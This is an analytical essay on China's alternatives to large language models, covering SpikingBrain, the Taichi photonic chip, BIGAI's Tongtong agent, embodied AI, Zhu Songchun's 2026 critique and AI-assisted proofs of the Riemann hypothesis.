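A neuron in the brain adds up the signals it receives and fires a brief pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The rest of the time it is silent and uses little energy. An ordinary artificial neuron passes on a number at every step, and the computer multiplies even a number close to zero by a weight. If artificial neurons sent spikes, a suitable chip could add the weight instead of multiplying by it, and would do so only when a spike arrived.

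Realistic spiking neurons are hard to train in large networks, so the researchers simplified them. Their method sets a threshold based on the average size of the signals, then divides each signal by the threshold and rounds to the nearest whole number to get the number of spikes. With a threshold of 0.25, a signal of 1.3 becomes five spikes and a signal of 0.1 becomes none. Five in binary is 101, so the neuron can send it in three time steps as spike, silence, spike, with each step counting for twice as much as the next.

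On an ordinary AI chip, however, there are no spikes. The chip calculates with the rounded numbers, much as it would for any model whose numbers engineers had rounded to make it run more efficiently. The team ran its main benchmarks without this rounding. On a separate set of tests, switching on the spiking scheme lowered the average score from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger one.

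Pan and colleagues estimate that using spikes could cut the energy used for arithmetic by 97.7% compared with 16-bit numbers, a factor of about 43. Ordinary 8-bit arithmetic would account for a factor of 6.5, and spikes would add a further factor of nearly 7. These figures are based on published values for older circuits and assume an idealised chip that does nothing between spikes. They give a reason to build such a chip, but they were not measured on one.

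#### What it inherited from Qwen

Both models began as Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model trained on 18 trillion tokens. The researchers copied its parameters, replaced its attention mechanism and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens. They say this is about 2% of the data that a comparable model normally needs. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6 × 10^21 operations for the conversion to SpikingBrain-7B and about 8 × 10^23 for Alibaba's original training, so Alibaba's share of the total compute was more than 99%.

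The team tested Qwen again alongside each of its own models, with slightly different software each time.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B (retested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge, Chinese) | 71.6 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 69.8 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
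| ARC-C (school science) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

Qwen scored higher on every test, even against a model with about ten times as many parameters. Keeping most of Qwen's ability after such a big change to its design is still an achievement in converting large models, but it doesn't show how well the new design would learn from scratch.

The smaller model is faster, but how much faster depends heavily on the length of the text. Given a million tokens, it began its answer 26.5 times as fast as Qwen. The better-known figure of more than 100 times is for four million tokens, a length at which the researchers could not run Qwen and had to extrapolate. At 128,000 tokens, the length of a long book, the advantage was between 1.4 and 2.75 times. The gain on an ordinary chatbot question would be much smaller.

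#### The chips

The team trained SpikingBrain on Chinese hardware, a cluster of several hundred MetaX C550 chips that ran for more than two weeks without interruption. Training the smaller model reached 23.4% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 25.8% on Nvidia's A800 with the same settings. The engineers had to use older versions of standard software and deal with memory errors and stalls, but the run is good evidence that MetaX chips can train models of this size. The team measured the million-token speed-up on Nvidia H100s.

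Converting a model takes much less computation than training one from scratch. Each MetaX chip processed 1,558 tokens a second, and at that rate 500 of them would need about nine months to process the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen. A laboratory can use this method without using American chips, but someone still has to train the original model. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, was among the companies that went to Southeast Asia for Nvidia chips in 2025.

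#### The 2026 successor

The institute's next model depended even more on existing large models. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B into a model with 5 billion parameters, using only 14 billion tokens for the main conversion. They relied partly on distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the original's outputs and internal signals. The language version and a second version that handles images together took fewer than 7,000 chip-hours, or about $13,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia A100s, which fall under the 2022 export controls.

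They also made the attention more exact. Nine of the 36 layers now use a method from Moonshot AI that selects the most relevant blocks of text and compares tokens exactly within them, and the last layer has full attention. In the researchers' measurements at four million tokens, the new model began its answer ten times as fast as Qwen. The first model's hundredfold advantage was an extrapolation.

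The reasoning version scored almost the same as Qwen's on general knowledge (68.4 against 68.6 on MMLU). On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition it scored 33% against Qwen's 77%, and further distillation from Qwen raised its score to 47%. Pan and colleagues blame the gap in mathematics on a lack of hard problems in the training data. That may be right, but it can't explain the model's weakness on long texts, which it was designed to handle. Before any training in reasoning, it scored 50.9 against Qwen's 62.3 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts.

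The estimated energy savings also shrank when the team simulated a circuit for the spikes. The circuit used 46.5% less power than a conventional 8-bit design at the same clock speed, whereas the 2025 estimate was 85% less energy than 8-bit arithmetic. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the simulated circuit is closer to something a factory could make.

### Taichi

Taichi would save energy by running neural networks on photonic hardware. An electronic chip calculates by switching transistors and moving charge along wires, both of which use energy. A photonic chip represents numbers as the brightness or phase of light. As the light spreads out, some waves add together and others cancel, which produces the weighted sums that make up most of a neural network's computation. The calculation takes as long as the light needs to cross the chip.

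Optical neural networks had stayed small because small errors build up as light passes through successive layers. The Tsinghua University team that presented Taichi in *Science* in April 2024 made its network broad and shallow, split each task into many easier ones and combined the answers. Taichi's reported efficiency is 160 trillion operations per second per watt, more than a hundred times the figure of about 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100 at full power, but this overstates Taichi's advantage because the H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and light carries numbers less precisely.

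The network had 13.96 million artificial neurons. It sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 classes with 91.89% accuracy, and it generated short pieces of music and pictures in the style of famous artists. Electronic computers could do such things years earlier. A large language model has billions of parameters, which a chip must repeatedly fetch from memory, and a photonic chip must also convert signals between light and electricity. The efficiency of the calculations alone gives little indication of how much time and energy those steps take.

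In August 2024 the same group reported in *Nature* that it could train optical networks with millions of parameters, using light for most of the calculation. The result made cheaper training more plausible, though the networks were far smaller than a language model.

Taichi could help China get around the chip controls because its optical components are much larger than modern transistors and don't require the most advanced factories. But it is a new kind of chip rather than a new theory of intelligence, although the title of the *Science* paper includes "artificial general intelligence". If engineers could scale it up much further, its most obvious use would be to run large models.

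### Tongtong

Zhu Songchun's virtual child is a more direct test of "small data, big tasks". The South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing* describes what the first version did for visitors in 2024. If visitors set it to like tidiness, it straightened a crooked picture frame without being asked, and fetched a stool if the frame was too high. When someone spilled milk, it found a towel and wiped up the milk.

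According to the abstract of a 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Tongtong has its own value system, whose desires and goals generate its plans and actions. BIGAI's July 2026 brochure divides the design into two parts, one representing what the agent values and the other representing how the physical world and society work. The agent looks for a change that would be an improvement by its values, then uses its knowledge of the world to work out how to make it. As in Zhu's earlier programs, the built-in knowledge could reduce the data needed.

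BIGAI launched version 3.0 of Tongtong on 29 March 2026. He Liang (2026), in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, reports that it can follow complex instructions, plan its movements and keep a consistent personality through a conversation. It trains in a simulated town with more than a hundred detailed indoor scenes and an outdoor city area. It can also set its own learning goals, search the internet, read books and watch videos. A BIGAI engineer said that its visible chain of reasoning prevents the false statements common in large models. Everyone quoted in the article works at BIGAI.

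The article does not give the system's size, the amount of training data or the number of chips used, so readers cannot calculate any saving in computing power. Simulating a town with realistic physics also takes computing power, and BIGAI's brochure advertises a high-performance GPU platform to prospective researchers. The brochure also promotes a chip company linked to the institute. The company's planned processor would speed up causal reasoning, but it would also run Transformers and very large mixture-of-experts models, and work with Nvidia's CUDA software. This makes commercial sense because most customers use large models, but it also suggests that BIGAI's partners expect such models to remain in use for some time.

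#### Who tested it

BIGAI measures Tongtong against the development of children. Zhu had put the first version at the level of a three- or four-year-old. *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End* (Yin, Lu and Li, 2025) put version 2.0 at five to six in March 2025 and reported that the researchers expected it to reach six by the end of the year. A year later BIGAI gave the same five-to-six range for version 3.0, and repeated it in the July brochure. Either Tongtong had made little developmental progress, or the scale is too coarse to show it.

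The institute also devised the scale. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-authored, proposed judging AGI by how an agent acts in simulated physical and social settings. The test has five levels and covers values as well as abilities such as vision, language and movement. The design is reasonable if AGI must live among people, but a system's developers are poorly placed to be its only examiners. A mental age can also mislead, because a real five-year-old can learn a new game in an unfamiliar house, whereas Tongtong operates in a world its designers built.

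BIGAI did test large models in a similar world. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models eight kinds of household task, such as setting a table, tidying a room or building with blocks. At each step, a model received three views of the room and a list of the objects in sight. It wrote down its reasoning and chose an action for a virtual body to carry out, such as moving forward or picking up a cup.

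The models did badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 24.5 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 21.5. The best scores were 69 for choosing gifts and 54 for counting objects, but no model got above 8 for jigsaw puzzles or 5 for working out what buttons do. The researchers had not trained the models for this environment, so unfamiliar controls may explain part of the failure. Even so, the results support Zhu's complaint that the large models of 2025 were poor at everyday physical tasks.

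Tongtong is not one of the 17. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, a public ranking based on the same tasks, lists the top five, all large models. The fifth averages 20.5, so either Tongtong scored no higher than that or, much more likely, BIGAI has not entered it. The brochure says that Tongtong beats data-driven large models on learning efficiency, autonomy and interpretability, and this ranking would be the natural place to prove that.

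A second ranking, on BIGAI's *General Testing* page, is much more favourable to large models. On tasks generated for homes the models had not seen, people scored 74.7 and OpenAI's o3 scored 67.7. The same model had averaged 22.9 on the household tasks. The gap between large models and people evidently depends heavily on which test BIGAI uses.

Laboratories independent of BIGAI may soon be able to make the missing comparison between Tongtong and a current large model. In May 2026 Beijing's market regulator issued a city standard, DB11/T 2520, for testing the visual abilities of AGI in the home, effective from September. If an independent laboratory gave both systems the same tasks and recorded the data and compute each had used, the result would be more informative than another estimate of mental age.

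### Robots, data and Nvidia

Embodied AI has much wider support in China than Tongtong, and its supporters offer a different answer to the limits of large models. *China's Embodied AI*, a December 2025 CSET study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, says embodied AI appeals because a robot can collect its own data for as long as it works, while language models learn from other people's descriptions of the world. A network of robots could also share what each one learns, which the study says would shorten the path to AGI, though it calls these advantages theoretical.

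More data does not replace compute, however, because a model still has to process it. China produced about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *Embodied AI*, a MERICS report by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026). If each robot worked 2,400 hours a year and recorded ten images a second, and a model turned each image into 256 tokens, they would generate about 280 trillion tokens a year, 19 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Developers would discard most of these tokens because much of the footage would be repetitive, but even a tenth would be nearly twice V3's total.

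Robot data could therefore make up for a shortage of text while increasing the demand for chips. It would save compute only if a model learned far more from a token of experience than from a token of text. This is possible, because a robot can learn cause and effect by trying things. A laboratory that BIGAI runs with Tsinghua reports an algorithm for robot decisions that needs 10% less data for the same performance, which is useful but far from enough to offset a large American lead in compute.

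Many of the most advanced robots also use large models. A vision-language-action model uses a language model to interpret camera images and an instruction, then produces movements. Google DeepMind introduced this design. Chang and colleagues write that Chinese developers still look to American research for advances in robot intelligence. Such a robot relies on the results of large-scale training, much as SpikingBrain did.

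Chinese government plans for embodied AI include large models and computing infrastructure. In November 2023 the industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models, and Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 includes a large model for the same purpose. Shanghai's April 2025 list of projects began with computing infrastructure for training embodied AI. Mu-ming Poo, the neuroscientist who wanted to give large models bodies, said that a language model could serve as the robot's brain. These examples come from the study by Hannas and colleagues, which describes embodied AI as a "complement or alternative" to large models, and they fit "complement" much better.

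China's advantage is in the robot's body, because its electric-car industry already makes batteries, motors and sensors that robot companies can use. Chinese humanoid makers still depend on Nvidia's chips and software for the brain, though Baidu, Alibaba and XPeng are working on replacements. A mobile robot also needs an onboard computer or a fast connection to one, so a large fleet would add to demand for chips even after training had finished.

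The robots are not yet general-purpose either. MERICS finds that they seldom act on their own in the videos that made them famous, because engineers program the movements in advance or control the robots remotely. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, said that humanoids in Chinese factories were half as efficient as people.

### Cheaper to run, cheaper to train or more general

People often describe all these systems as needing less compute, which can refer to running a model or training one. Using less compute to run a model lets China serve more users with the chips it has, while using less for training would let a Chinese laboratory create a new model with fewer chips. Neither reduction makes a system better at unfamiliar tasks, which progress towards AGI requires.

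| System | Cheaper to run | Cheaper to train | More general |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain | Yes on long texts; energy savings estimated or simulated | Cheap to convert; not tested from scratch | No, mostly weaker than the Qwen models it came from |
| Taichi | Yes per operation, on small networks | Only for small optical networks, in later work | No |
| Tongtong | No figures | No figures | Claimed by its developers, without a comparable score |
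| Embodied AI | No | No | New physical skills, mostly in limited tasks |

SpikingBrain has the strongest measurements, and they support the efficiency view because the method reduces the computing power needed to run existing large models. To support a different route to AGI, the institute could train its design and an ordinary Transformer from scratch at several sizes, on the same data, and compare how fast each improves with compute, as Kaplan and colleagues did for Transformers and LSTMs. This would be expensive, but the institute could start with small models, using the several hundred MetaX chips that trained SpikingBrain.

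## 2026: the argument tested against stronger large models

In July 2026, Zhu Songchun returned to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI trade show, after staying away for seven years. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address, and on 19 July Zhu spoke for an hour against the thinking behind the AI boom. Four months later, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic and its large model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result that is hard to reconcile with what Zhu had said such models could not do.

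### Zhu's case in July 2026

In the published text of his speech, Zhu describes the boom as a "trio" performed by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. Technology companies need money, investors need a story of growth, and the US government needs a way to stay ahead of China. The belief that AGI is near serves all three and draws trillions of dollars from around the world into American data centres, power grids and chip factories. Zhu compares this with the internet bubble of 1999, which burst, but the fibre-optic cables and trained engineers stayed in the United States and supported twenty years of technological dominance. He thinks Washington tolerates the AI bubble for the same reason.

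That comparison is a poor argument for staying out of the race. If Zhu is right, the United States gains lasting power stations, factories and engineers even if large models never reach AGI, and a country that built nothing would be further behind when the bubble burst. AI chips, however, go out of date within a few years, so they are a less lasting gain than fibre was.

Zhu said that businesses had used three mistaken beliefs to attract investment: that large language models amount to AGI, that more data, parameters and compute will make AGI emerge, and that AI might wipe out humanity. His example of the third was Anthropic, which he said had called its Mythos 5 model too dangerous for the public while preparing to sell shares. But earlier in the same speech he said that the US government had made Anthropic cut off overseas users from Mythos 5 and another model in June 2026, on grounds of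 national security. He took this as proof that advanced AI had become a strategic resource. A company can exaggerate the power of a strategically important model, but if Mythos 5 is that important, less of its reputation can be marketing.

Zhu was more careful in an interview at the conference with Tencent's technology news service (Xiaojing, 2026, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*). Asked whether chips and compute were China's main bottleneck, he said that chips mattered and that China needed hardware and software under its own control, but that people should not blame every problem on "not enough cards" (卡不够), meaning GPUs. He argued that compute was valuable only with the right architecture, a clear task and real demand, and that buying chips in bulk and building computing centres without these could waste money.

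Zhu gave two reasons why more compute would not lead to AGI. He compared large models to a student who receives piles of exam papers in advance but never learns to organise knowledge or think, and so gains no general ability. He also argued from biology that each species has its own cognitive architecture, and that no amount of training takes an animal beyond the limits of that architecture. In his view, large models have a limit too, because they lack a stable model of the world, a grasp of causes, goals and values.

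Zhu therefore did not use the chip shortage as a reason for a different route, and he played it down even when an interviewer raised it, which fits the replacement view. Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* (2026) quotes him answering the usual complaint about foreign "chokeholds" by saying that others have a grip on China's thinking rather than its neck. He said America proposes concepts and China explains them. He also called original thought the best protection against competitors, because they can copy compute, data and models but cannot reproduce a basic theory by chasing it.

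The history of large models suggests that a good theory spreads between countries more easily than chips do. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and Chinese companies were soon building on it. DeepSeek published its methods for saving compute, and its rivals could study them within days. Zhu has published his own theory in books that anyone can buy.

Zhu, the leading critic of large models, also listed embodied AI as a bubble, after facial recognition, the metaverse and the "hundred models" of 2023. So he thinks investors have overrated both large models and the alternative with the most government support in China.

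#### What falling share prices can show

Technology shares were falling when Zhu spoke, and the editors who published the speech cited the fall when they called his criticism far-sighted. Xiaojing also wrote that events were partly confirming Zhu's view. But share prices depend on expected profits. Investors have lost fortunes on railways and internet companies that built things people still use, and they could lose money on large models that work.

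Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, made this distinction at another event during the conference. According to Lü Qian's *学者论道AI浪潮* (2026), he said that the technology was not a bubble, but that parts of the industry and some companies were showing signs of one. He credited scale with real advances, and said that new abilities emerged in GPT-3 once its parameter count approached the number of synapses in the human brain. That exaggerates GPT-3's size, since it had 175 billion parameters and a brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses.

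Li Guojie, who had called for efficiency before raw compute after DeepSeek's success, shared some of Zhu's scientific doubts. According to the summary of his views in 21st Century Business Herald's *李国杰院士拆解AI赛道三大核心命题* (2026), he thought in July that Transformers alone were unlikely to produce true AGI, but his priorities still included a complete Chinese computing system, from chips to software, along with trustworthy AI.

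### A commentary that did link the chip limits to a new route

*China's Strategy to Win the AI Race*, a Caixin commentary of 12 May 2026, makes the connection that Zhu avoided. According to the computer-generated digest published with it, China is turning to a redesign of cognition while President Trump restricts its access to semiconductors. The digest describes large language models as the first "growth curve" of AI, which is flattening because compute and good text are in short supply. It presents BIGAI's value-driven agents and "small data, big tasks" approach as the source of China's second curve. The digest also includes a prediction that by 2030 there will be an AGI unlike today's models, with Shanghai start-ups in the lead.

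Caixin's public page names no author, but the article is clearly connected to Zhu's institute. It promotes the Zhangke Tongzhi Incubator, which BIGAI and a Shanghai venture capital firm launched in August 2025, and it takes its comparison between wasteful AI and a 20-watt human brain from the incubator's general manager, Li Wei. The article is best read as advocacy for a group seeking support. Its timing also weakens the argument about chips, because by then Washington was willing to license the H200 and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it.

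The commentary opens by claiming that leading academics and companies are "quietly abandoning the scaling laws". The evidence in the digest comes largely from outside China. Yann LeCun complains that language models have no model of the world, and Fei-Fei Li complains that they have no physical perception. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for a company called Ineffable Intelligence, which will use reinforcement learning instead of relying on human data. These are serious researchers with real alternatives, but they made their names at Western companies and universities, so if a new paradigm does replace large models, it may well come from the West. Learning without human data also still takes compute, since computers had to play all of AlphaGo Zero's practice games.

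The incubator's start-ups are meant to represent the era after large language models. Some search for useful proteins, build 3D models or inspect railways. But another, Infiniflow, sells RAGFlow, software that finds relevant passages in a company's documents and passes them to a large language model to help it answer questions.

### What the proofs show about reasoning

Zhu's most testable claim in July was that a large language model is essentially a tool for matching statistical patterns, without real understanding, reasoning or knowledge of causes. In 2024 he had named mathematics as one of the things such models could not reason about. Mathematics is a good test because other people can check the answer.

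The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. At some values of s the function equals zero. Apart from a simple, well-understood set, Riemann proposed, all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

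The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in that estimate is at most about x^θ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The smaller θ is, the more regular the primes are, and the smallest possible value is 1/2.

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. Huxiu's *OpenAI突放722份数学手稿* (2026) reports that one result was a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10^20, which is about 2.2 × 10^18, to roughly 3 × 10^17. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^10. The release also included a faster way to multiply large matrices and a proof of the four-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture,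 which is about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. They had made partial progress by August, when Anthropic reported that Claude had raised a related result from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Sina Tech's *AI攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). The 41.6% figure matches the share of zeros that mathematicians had proved to have a real part of 1/2.

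Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and it came to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps, and a small program called the kernel rejects any that does not. A person still has to check that the statement being proved is the right one. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof on 21 November, as Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib社区正式确认Alpöge与Claude合作的黎曼猜想形式化证明正确* (2026) describes. They found that the code stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly, that dozens of people had compiled it, that nobody had altered a definition to make the problem easier, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

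Zhu's comparison with exam papers fails here, because mathematicians had looked for an answer for 167 years and nobody could have given Claude one in advance. The comparison with a parrot fails for the same reason, since there was no existing proof to repeat. "Statistical pattern matching" may still be a fair description of how a large model chooses each token. But if pattern matching can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the description is no longer useful for predicting what such a model will be unable to do.

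#### Replies open to the critics

Scale alone did not produce these results. Recent models also depend on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and Lean catches invalid steps. Zhu may therefore still be right that enlarging a model is not sufficient. By 2026, however, no leading laboratory was doing only that, so his point does not count against the systems American companies were building, which also need a great deal of compute.

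Others accept the proofs but deny that the models understand them. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, wrote in a guest article for the mathematician Terence Tao's blog that proofs were only ever a stand-in for human understanding, the real aim of mathematics, and that they are less useful as a measure once AI can produce them without understanding (translated in 新智元, 2026, *陶哲轩博客爆上热搜*). James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that AI had done only the last part of the work, after decades of human effort. Alpöge's attempt to put the proof into ordinary language filled more than 250,000 pages. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist like Maynard, expected mathematicians to understand it within five years.

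These are good reasons for mathematicians to keep working, but they are weak evidence about whether the model reasoned, because human mathematicians also build on earlier work and write proofs that hardly anyone else can follow. A government that wants a problem solved often needs only a correct answer, without an explanation.

Zhu's point about causes holds up much better. A model can prove a theorem by deduction from fixed assumptions, without finding out how the world responds to its actions, so the late 2026 results barely test causal reasoning. The large models of 2025 scored poorly on BIGAI's household tasks, and the obvious next step is to give the same tasks to their successors. Huxiu's article on the OpenAI release similarly argues that mathematics and programming moved first because computers can check the answers quickly and cheaply, while progress in chemistry, medicine and high-energy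 physics has to wait for experiments.

#### Did compute buy the results?

According to the same article, OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took 88 hours and several million dollars of computing, while the October results took an average of about three hours each at the level of computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers get. Supporters of the efficiency view can cite this fall in cost within weeks. Those who think compute decides the contest can answer that only a company with a great many chips could have spent millions on one problem or trained the model.

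OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts and the details of its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the results came from better methods and how much from more chips. Nobody has settled the matter by testing whether a laboratory with few chips could get the same results with the same methods. But the results weaken one common objection to spending on compute. *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (Lu, May 2026) warned of deep long-term concerns if huge investment in chips continued without "milestone breakthroughs". Six months later there had been several such breakthroughs, though it was not yet clear that the investment would pay off.

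### Goals, values and social understanding

Zhu has another reply, based on a definition of AGI he gave before the proofs appeared. In the July interview, he defined AGI much as he had in 2024, as a system that can perform unlimited tasks, sets its own goals and has its own values. His framework describes an agent by its cognitive architecture (C), its abilities (U) and its values (V). A model that answers questions on request has only part of this, however hard the questions. By these criteria, Claude's ability to help prove the Riemann hypothesis matters less than its lack of any motive of its own for doing so.

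He added social intelligence as the last barrier to AGI. By this he meant understanding rights and responsibilities, guessing what people intend, reading between the lines and taking part in complex cooperation. Xiaojing reports him as saying that all current large models fail completely at this. He cited no test results for this sweeping claim in the interview. Guangming Online reports that Tongtong came first overall in an "authoritative" assessment and beat GPT-5 on six tasks, but it does not name the assessment or give the scores. GPT-5 was also almost a year old by then.

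Zhu had been writing about agents with their own values since 2017, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing the definition after losing the argument. But he had also argued that large models cannot reason, and he can no longer rely on that claim. His definitions of AGI also vary. In an essay for the *People's Daily*, which the Chinese military's news site reposted on 25 October 2026 as *以中国之思想，创世界之科技*, he described AGI as a system that learns, reasons and makes decisions across fields and matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task. Mathematics matters a great deal under that definition, which does not include self-set goals, although he went on to say that the ultimate aim was an agent with a complete system of values.

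#### Why the reply does not save the strategy

Even if Zhu is right that AGI needs all of these things, falling behind in large models could still hurt China, because governments compete over what AI can do for them as well as over AGI. They want systems that find flaws in software, design drugs and weapons, and speed up research. A person can set the goals for this work, and a ministry might even prefer a system that does not choose its own tasks.

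Zhu accepts part of this. He told Xiaojing that whether large models lead to AGI and whether they are useful to industry were "of course two different things", and he named conversation, writing and programming help as uses. The distinction is sound, but it weakens the case for leaving the race. If large models can be extremely powerful without being AGI, a country that neglected them because they were not AGI would lose that power.

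Chinese mathematicians drew this kind of conclusion from the Riemann proof. The proof appeared during a Shenzhen conference for the 200th anniversary of Riemann's birth. Yau called an online press conference the next evening, two days after the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. He objected to US limits on Chinese scholars' use of AI and called for open source and fair competition. His younger colleague Xu Wenqiang wanted more investment, seeing a chance for Chinese models to catch up. In Huxiu's account, neither suggested that China needed a different kind of AI.

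Even if value-driven agents eventually do everything large models can and more, as Zhu might answer, the laboratories with the best large models may be the best placed to discover what comes next. A model that can prove hard theorems can work on theories of learning, and one that writes programs can test thousands of new designs. Giving up large models could therefore make it harder for China to find the alternative first.

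In the October essay he argued instead that competition over AGI was ultimately cultural, because countries can catch up in technology and copy models, while the values a civilisation gives its agents determine where they go in the long run. If so, chips would matter less. But the argument depends on China being able to catch up and copy, so somebody in China has to keep building large models.

His most practical proposal is for China to focus on social intelligence, which he considers a weakness of foreign systems. His team has built a simulator based on a real urban district and anonymised data on as many as a million people or more. It represents individuals, organisations and society as a whole. Guangming Online reports that authorities have used the platform in Wuhan and for shipping at the Three Gorges to reduce congestion, warn of risks and assess policies. The simulator might be valuable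 even if it doesn't lead to AGI. However, nobody has published how much compute it uses, and simulating a city's population in detail probably takes a lot.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Advocates of a different route also argue that a follower who builds large models will stay behind. So far this is true, but the best American models have been only months ahead. According to rankings that the researcher Sebastian Raschka discussed in December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released that October, was as of 3 December the best model whose parameters anyone could download. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba claimed its new Qwen4-Max could rival the models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

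Chinese commentators treat these models as a national success. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) introduces an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong by saying that the models had "delivered one global shock after another" and brought Washington close to panic. This description is partisan, but it explains why few officials would want to abandon the models causing the alarm.

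A gap of a few months can still matter a great deal when abilities improve quickly. Huxiu counts one AI result that mathematicians recognised in May 2026 and 372 groups of such results in OpenAI's October release. A Chinese laboratory five months behind on the same path would have been producing its first such result when OpenAI published hundreds. Comparing public models may also hide part of the gap, since OpenAI's October results came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

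This weakens the third step of the argument. The follower stays behind, as the argument's supporters say, but close enough to share in most of the gains, which a country would give up by leaving the race. The step would become much stronger if the gap began to widen, which depends on how the laboratories cope with fewer chips.

### What the laboratories do about scarce chips

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects what four specialists heard from Chinese developers and officials. In his part, Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, calls the chip shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The laboratories wanted more high-end chips but had reorganised their work around having too few. They trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. They also had engineers adapt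 models to Chinese chips and looked for more efficient algorithms. Graylin does not mention a change of paradigm among their responses.

The laboratories' idea of AGI gave them little reason to change. Graylin found that they generally defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. A large model can approach that goal one job at a time, without having desires of its own. DeepSeek thought AGI also required handling images and sound, so it was working on extending large models beyond text.

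#### Bigger machines from weaker chips

Chinese hardware companies responded by connecting more chips. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场* (Yang Jie, 2026) describes a hall full of "supernodes", cabinets of processors connected so fast that they work like a single computer. Huawei showed one with 1,024 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Sugon displayed an all-Chinese cluster of 100,000. A senior vice-president of the chip company Moore Threads told Yang that demand exceeded supply because models were growing from hundreds of billions of parameters to trillions and agents had to keep up to a million tokens in context. The executive has a commercial interest in reporting high demand, but a shortage of buyers would have been easy to notice.

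The machine Huawei exhibited performs 10^18 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but each chip performs only about 10^15, about half of Nvidia's rating for the H100, which was first sold in 2022. One developer Graylin met also placed Huawei's chips below the H100. Others put them about two generations behind the best foreign chips, close to Sun Ninghui's estimate in 2024.

The largest version of Huawei's machine has 8,192 chips. If it ran at a quarter of its theoretical speed, about the rate the MetaX chips reached in training SpikingBrain, it could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in 19 days. A run of 10^26 operations, the size Yang Zhilin of Moonshot had hoped for in 2024, would take about 19 months. One such machine is enough to train a model comparable to the best Chinese model of 2024, but a company competing with the newest American models would need many. Graylin adds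 that linking weaker chips helps with training more than it reduces the cost of running a model.

Software can make this hardware easier to use. Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a new version of FlagOS, which lets developers use 32 chips from 18 makers. This addresses Sun's complaint that Chinese companies had built incompatible systems. The academy also continued its work on the brain with a model for neuroscience and a large collection of brain data.

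#### New paradigms in theory

The leaders of the large-model companies did talk about new paradigms. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers AGI-Next, a Beijing meeting on 10 January 2026 where Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke. A summary published by the investment platform Longport mentions two ways China might overtake the United States. Returns from scaling might shrink until efficiency mattered most, or university researchers might start a paradigm shift, perhaps around 2026, as they got better access to compute.

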